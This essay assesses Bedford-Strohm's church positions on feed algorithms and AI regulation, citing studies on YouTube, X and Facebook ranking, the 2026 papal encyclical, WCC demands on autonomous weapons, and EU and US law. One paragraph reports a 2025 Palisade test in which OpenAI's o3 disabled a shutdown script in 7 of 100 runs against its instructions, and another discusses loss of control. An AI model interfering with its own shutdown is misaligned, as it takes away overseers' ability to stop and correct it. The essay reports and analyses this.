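In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the fifth step directly. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched a first video and then kept choosing from four recommendations. For one group, three of the four leaned the same way as the video they had just watched, while the other group got two from each side. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched a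 fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

The participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the research group's own laboratory, CSSLab. That is a short time for anyone to become an extremist, and Liu and colleagues accept that years of viewing might have an effect, or that a small group of susceptible people might react differently. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so the unnamed studies Bedford-Strohm mentioned may have correctly described an earlier system.

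In a 2020 sample of 1,181 Americans, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, found that most viewing of extremist YouTube channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many had subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who had not subscribed rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw. This suggests that YouTube radicalizes people less than it supplies videos to those who already hold extreme views.

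Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, come closer to measuring what Bedford-Strohm feared, because they followed people for a year and asked about support for groups that break the law or use violence. The 52 participants who became markedly more extreme watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance than the 286 whose views stayed stable. But nobody assigned them those videos, so the anger may have attracted people who were already changing. The 52 participants' exposure to anger also fell over the year, though it should have risen if the feed had been drawing them deeper.

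The best evidence for a real effect comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 completed the study. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often, and posts by political activists 27 per cent more often. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events. They were, for instance, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

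This supports much of what Bedford-Strohm said. A more engaging feed crowded out journalism and changed political opinions. But it moved people in one direction, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. So the first two steps of his argument are sound, the next two hold in part, and the last is unproven for most users. The claim about the century's most powerful instruments for making extremists goes well beyond this evidence.

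### Dignity as a measure for algorithms

In Landau he opposed the advertising model and said that algorithms should be guided by human dignity instead of sabotaging it. He also said the public should be able to hold companies to account for how they design their algorithms, and he wanted the big platforms to rank well-researched journalism high as a result. These demands do not depend on the claim about extremists, because a company that lets its feed bury reporting when outrage earns more is responsible for that choice even if no reader joins an extremist group.

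Dignity is more useful as a minimum standard than as a way of ranking posts. It is a reason against showing content that treats a group of people as vermin, but it doesn't help decide whether a report on pensions should appear above a cat video. The preference for good journalism is much easier to put into practice. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried something close to it in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. Some users got the normal feed and the rest got one of five alternatives. One of these added posts from 95 credible news outlets of differing politics, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

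Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but it is roughly how much the gap grows in two and a half years at the long-run American rate. The version that added news was one of two with a significant effect of their own. It also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse and did not increase their knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change by the platforms themselves might do more. Somebody would still have to choose the 95 outlets, and many of the people Bedford-Strohm wants to protect would worry if a government did so.

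The European Union has since moved some way towards his position on public accountability. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their ranking systems and to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The experiment on X suggests that such a feed may come too late for existing users. Turning the algorithm off did not move their opinions back, probably because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

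### Leave, replace or stay

In Berlin, Bedford-Strohm discussed two proposals made by others. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier recommends leaving the commercial networks for networks funded by subscriptions. If users pay, the company no longer needs to sell their attention. Ulrich Wilhelm, a former chairman of the German public broadcasting association ARD, wanted a publicly funded international platform governed by shared values such as human dignity rather than by shareholders.

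Both would remove the first step of the argument, but they differ in who pays, which matters under the option for the poor. A monthly fee that is trivial in Munich is out of reach for someone who already spends 15 per cent of their income on a gigabyte of data. Bedford-Strohm did not draw this conclusion, although it follows from his own figures. A public platform could be free to use, but it would have to attract users away from networks where their friends already are, and it would need protection from the governments that fund it.

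In 2020 Wilhelm and Henning Kagermann worked out his idea in a paper for acatech, the German academy of engineering. Public institutions have since tried parts of it, but on a far smaller scale than the alternative to Facebook and YouTube that Wilhelm had in mind. In 2023 the German broadcaster ZDF joined public broadcasters from Canada, Belgium and Switzerland in the Public Spaces Incubator, which develops tools for online discussion. The EU's data protection supervisor launched EU Voice, a small social network for EU institutions, in 2022, but closed it in 2024 after failing to find another institution to take it over.

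In Landau, Bedford-Strohm said the church should stay on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, keep criticising the companies and build alternatives where it can. A boycott would send a clear signal against monopolies, he said, but it would change little and the church would lose its influence over them. Stray and colleagues' results give his position some support, because they suggest that a company could improve its feed without ruining its business. With their altered feeds, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 19 seconds more on X.

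His reasoning has a gap, though, because a church that rules out a boycott gives up the threat of leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that complaints carry more weight when that threat is credible. The church also has its own reason to stay. Bedford-Strohm told the same audience that a two-minute morning video on a Bible verse reaches far more people for the effort than any sermon or lecture. He may still be right that a boycott would achieve little because the platforms would barely notice the church's absence, but that also gives them little reason to respond to its criticism unless legislators take it up.

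## Ten theses and a call for rules: the statements of 2026

Bedford-Strohm presented ten theses on AI in his opening remarks to the executive committee of the World Council of Churches on 8 June 2026. In the council's summary, he argued that people should neither simply condemn AI nor embrace it with enthusiasm (World Council of Churches, 2026). He asked how to use its "life-affirming potential" while limiting the risks, and said that the rules had not developed as fast as the technology. "We urgently need a vivid discussion on these rules in global civil society," he said. He called responsibility the central characteristic of how human beings handle AI.

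Hardly anyone defends either extreme, so the summary alone gives a government little guidance. His remarks on the companies are more informative. In 2021 he worried mainly about what their algorithms show people. Now he said that they also have power over the knowledge that drives sectors of the economy and society. A language model that summarises research for a doctor affects what she knows about her work, whereas a feed affects what she reads in the evening, and the company that runs the model can change its answers for every doctor who uses it at once.

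### Anomie

The complaint that rules lag behind goes back to the Landau lecture of September 2021, where Bedford-Strohm borrowed the term anomie from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Durkheim described what happened when factories replaced workshops. Employers and workers no longer lived side by side, and manufacturers produced for distant buyers they never met. The old rules of the trades had lost their force, and new ones had not yet formed. Durkheim thought that rules grow out of habits between people who deal with each other regularly, so they cannot form when conditions change too fast for habits to settle. In *Suicide* (1897) he argued that this lack of rules harms individuals too. He attributed the rise in suicides during both sudden booms and crashes to people losing their sense of what they can reasonably expect.

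Bedford-Strohm told his audience in Landau that digitalisation had put society in the same position. He described anomie as a lack of ethical and legal rules for dealing responsibly with new technologies. Overcoming it, he said, would take a public discussion in which people reinterpret their ethical traditions for the new situation.

Durkheim expected less from discussion. He wrote that nobody can improvise a new morality in the quiet of a study, and he wanted associations of employers and workers in each occupation to develop the rules. Something like this happened in Hollywood in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. After a strike of almost five months, the screenwriters' union and the studios agreed that AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work and that studios must tell writers when they give them such text. The people affected had bargaining power and a specific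 dispute, which a discussion in global civil society may lack.

"Lack of rules" was also too strong for Europe in 2021. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act five months before the lecture. But the history of that Act supports the milder claim that rules lag behind technology. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on such models.

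### The Ten Commandments as rules for digital life

Bedford-Strohm's example of an old tradition in a new situation was *Freiheit digital* (digital freedom), a memorandum on the Ten Commandments that the EKD published in 2021, when he chaired its council. He found its main thesis very convincing, that the commandments make freedom possible and are not primarily prohibitions. This fits the story in Exodus, where God gives them to people he has just led out of slavery. The memorandum uses the Reformed numbering, in which the Sabbath is the fourth commandment, while Lutherans count it as the third.

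The Sabbath is the easiest of his examples to turn into law. Bedford-Strohm said that being reachable always and everywhere makes people ill in the long run, and he asked for clear rules on time offline. Since 2017, French law has required larger companies to negotiate with their staff over a right to disconnect.

The commandment against false witness is harder to apply. It originally protected defendants from lying witnesses, and Bedford-Strohm used it against algorithms that push hateful or nonsensical content. But an algorithm that ranks posts does not testify to anything. Language models have since produced a closer case. In 2024 a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered falsely that he had murdered two of his sons. This was plainly false witness against a neighbour, but no witness had lied, so lawyers have to decide whose statement it was. Writing on German law, the research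 network DFN (2026) puts the liability on whoever can be treated as having made the AI's statement their own. This is Bedford-Strohm's principle in legal form, since the aim is to find a person or company to answer for the words.

### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV used the same comparison with industrialisation. According to *Wie Papst Leo gegen die Verzweckung des Menschen argumentiert* (Neumann, 2026), he calls the handling of AI the "social question" of our time in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. In the nineteenth century, that term referred to the misery of industrial workers, which Leo XIII addressed in his 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum*, two years before Durkheim's book. The Vatican published the new encyclical on 25 May 2026, and Bedford-Strohm welcomed it the next day. According to the World Council of Churches, he hoped it would influence the public as much as *Laudato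 si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment. He also said that one goal of new rules should be "effective mechanisms to protect freedom and human dignity against data corporations".

The Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) shares Bedford-Strohm's foundations. It bases its social teaching on the human being as the image of the triune God and on the equal dignity of all, and it presents AI as a valuable tool that requires caution. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, finds its judgments on AI's promises and risks measured. The document is more specific than Bedford-Strohm about who should do what. It applies established principles, including subsidiarity, which means that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. It also has a separate part on responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI. Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *"AI" as a Challenge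 to Human Dignity*, reads the document as a call for global regulation with independent and effective oversight. He has a stake in this reading, because he also sees in it support for two proposals from his own research, one of them a United Nations agency for AI.

The pope is also more careful than Bedford-Strohm, who said in 2021 that robots are programmed. In a passage that the Holy See (2026) quoted at the United Nations in June, the pope warned that new technologies are not yet fully predictable, which makes it harder to judge their effects on people's dignity. Lawmakers can act on this warning, because if nobody can predict a system well, someone has to test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

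### What the World Council of Churches has asked for

Committees of the World Council of Churches (WCC), not Bedford-Strohm alone, worded its positions on AI. In June 2023 the central committee expressed concern about "the absence of effective regulation" of generative AI, according to the WCC, but acknowledged that narrowly limited uses of the technology were already proving useful. It asked member churches to press their governments to act swiftly on regulation and accountability, and to have their theological schools study what AI means for human self-understanding.

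The WCC has become stricter on weapons. In November 2022 its executive committee called for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, to be banned internationally before any state deploys them. The joint statement of June 2026, which more than 100 organisations signed, also opposes systems that only suggest targets.

The signatories give two main reasons. They consider AI too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and they argue that AI makes warfare more violent and dehumanising even when it works. The first reason will weaken if the systems improve. The second is a factual claim that doesn't depend on errors, but armies that use such systems dispute it. They say the systems make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. The signatories reply that experience in actual wars suggests the opposite.

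They also demand that those who deploy AI systems used to commit international crimes "must be held criminally responsible", as the World Council of Churches reported. The WCC's demand is very close to Bedford-Strohm's view that a machine cannot answer for what it does. But criminal law usually requires intent or at least recklessness. A commander who trusted a well-tested system and hit a school may have had neither, so prosecution could not always ensure that someone is held responsible.

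### Powerful companies or uncontrollable machines?

Some researchers fear that people will lose control of AI itself, which is a separate concern from companies having too much power. In that case, a system would pursue goals nobody intended, and nobody could correct it or switch it off. On 25 February 2026, the World Council of Churches (WCC) held an online panel on a related subject, artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. More than 200 people attended. The WCC's *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026) does not name Bedford-Strohm among the speakers.

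The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared AI to fire, which everyone supports when it cooks a meal and opposes when it burns down a neighbour's house. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, said that theologians should in principle welcome technology that relieves suffering, but ask who benefits in the short and long run. The WCC's Kenneth Mtata recalled that a church conference in Stockholm in 1925 had already asked what happens when human power outgrows human wisdom.

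These contributions are mostly about what people do with AI. Losing control of AI is more like a cooking fire that spreads by accident, a case Tegmark's comparison omits. He has certainly thought about it, since his institute asked in a 2023 open letter whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

Bedford-Strohm is chiefly concerned with the companies. In May 2026, he used the phrase "virtually uncontrollable" to describe their monopoly power. Other Protestants go further. The Reformed theologian Park (2025) told an assembly of Reformed churches that the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, was at hand. He urged the churches to take a confessional stance on AI, as they had on racial injustice in 1982. In Reformed usage, that means treating AI as a matter on which the gospel itself is at stake.

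There is some evidence for this problem. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before it had finished. In 7 of 100 runs the model disabled the script, although its instructions were to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and had no real consequences. But a system that sometimes interferes with its own shutdown doesn't fit the usual idea of an instrument, and the principle that "people are responsible for AI" is less reassuring if they can't stop it.

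His principle could still support a further conclusion here that he has not drawn. If people must be able to answer for what a machine does, nobody should deploy a machine that they cannot stop, because they would be promising to answer for something they cannot control. That would be a reason to prohibit some systems, whoever owns them. Breaking up the monopolies would not be enough, because a small company or a university could also build such a system.

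### The rules that exist

European law already contains part of what he wants. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law permits. Under the first two, the person can demand that a human review the case.

This rule may apply even when the machine in the benefits office only recommends a decision and an official signs it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be the decision if a bank relies heavily on it. An official who signs nearly everything the system proposes may therefore not count as a human decision-maker.

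The AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, which include decisions on public benefits. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The benefits office must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These duties come close to what "responsibility stays with humans" requires in practice, but the Act does not guarantee the official more than eight minutes per case.

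The applicant will have to wait, though, because the EU agreed this year to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks, which include loss of control under the EU's code of practice. The EU has been more specific about loss of control than Bedford-Strohm. The Act exempts military AI, so it does not address the WCC's concerns about weapons.

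As for monopolies, the Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts how the largest platforms may combine personal data and favour their own services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under the act. "Virtually uncontrollable" is therefore an exaggeration, though perhaps a forgivable one, since the fine was less than 0.2 per cent of Meta's yearly revenue.

The United States relies largely on promises from companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have internal and outside experts test new models before release. Companies made further voluntary commitments in September 2026. Outside testers can find faults that a company has missed, but a promise gives no rights to someone wrongly denied a benefit by an AI system. The 2023 commitments also carried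 no penalties, so they hardly meet Bedford-Strohm's demand for "effective mechanisms" against the companies.

### The case against strict rules

Most opponents of strict regulation still want some rules. When the German digital ministry presented its bill to implement the AI Act in March 2026, it promised companies quick legal certainty so that they could bring products to market. In the speech, published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the ministry rejected an expensive "Goldrandlösung" (gold-plated solution), which it said would complicate everything and improve nothing. It also rejected a new super-authority for AI, arguing that existing agencies already have the expertise.

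Bedford-Strohm could accept nearly all of that. He has not asked for a super-authority, and the ministry's wish for legal certainty supports his position, because companies also suffer when nobody knows which rules apply. He and the ministry would disagree if simpler rules meant that nobody was accountable for a system's mistakes.

President Donald Trump's administration objects on grounds of competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treats AI as a contest that the United States must win against rivals such as China, and proposes removing rules that hold companies back. A country that slows down alone may lose influence over how others build AI. This argument is strongest against national rules and much weaker against rules that bind both the United States and China. But such rules would require persuading both governments to sign and then checking that they comply,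 and a call for discussion in civil society is still far from achieving either.

An objection from poorer countries ought to trouble Bedford-Strohm more, given his option for the poor. In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, DeLashmutt (2026) grants that North Atlantic fears about AI are justified, but argues that resistance can be a luxury. Institutions that inherited fewer resources cannot so easily do without a cheap tool. A seminary with a small library may gain more from a chatbot than Heidelberg does. Rules can also hurt such institutions if only large companies can afford to comply with them. This is a good reason to place the duties on developers and keep them light for small users, but a weaker reason to have no duties, because a poor institution is also less able to detect a system's mistakes or sue over them.

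The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that societies can easily change the course of a new technology at first, but do not yet know what harm to expect. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. If he was right, some lag in regulation is unavoidable, and legislators who hurry may regulate the wrong thing, as the first draft of the AI Act shows.

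Bedford-Strohm's emphasis on responsibility partly addresses this problem, because legislators can decide who must answer for a harm without foreseeing it. Judged by his principle, European law has a gap. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for victims of AI to prove their claims in court, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongly refused housing benefit.

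### Are church appeals too general?

A lawmaker might object that "responsibility is central" doesn't help anyone decide which uses are high-risk, who pays or how large a fine should be. The European Commission, the White House and OpenAI could all endorse the sentence. In October 2026 five Swiss church bodies also published ten guidelines on AI, according to Christian Daily International's *Swiss churches across five traditions issue joint ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence*. Few legislators would oppose their leading idea either, which is that human dignity rather than technical capability should guide the use of AI.

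McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reported that *Magnifica humanitas* was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release. This shows that a church can get politicians' attention, but politicians risk little by endorsing a text that leaves the hard choices open.

A better reply comes from J. H. Oldham, a founder of the ecumenical movement, who proposed in the 1930s that churches work with "middle axioms", which are more definite than "love your neighbour" but leave the drafting of laws to others. Several of the demands in this debate are definite enough to qualify. A government can tell whether it has stopped using AI to select targets, and a platform can tell whether its feed ranks careful journalism above outrage. "We need a discussion on rules" is too vague, because nobody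 could say when they had complied with it.

The EKD has shown that a church can take a definite position and still be useful. In a 1965 memorandum, it questioned West Germany's claim to the territories east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, which had been under Polish and Soviet control since 1945. Many Germans who had fled those territories were furious. The memorandum helped prepare the public for the treaty that Willy Brandt's government signed with Poland five years later, although it contained no draft treaty itself.
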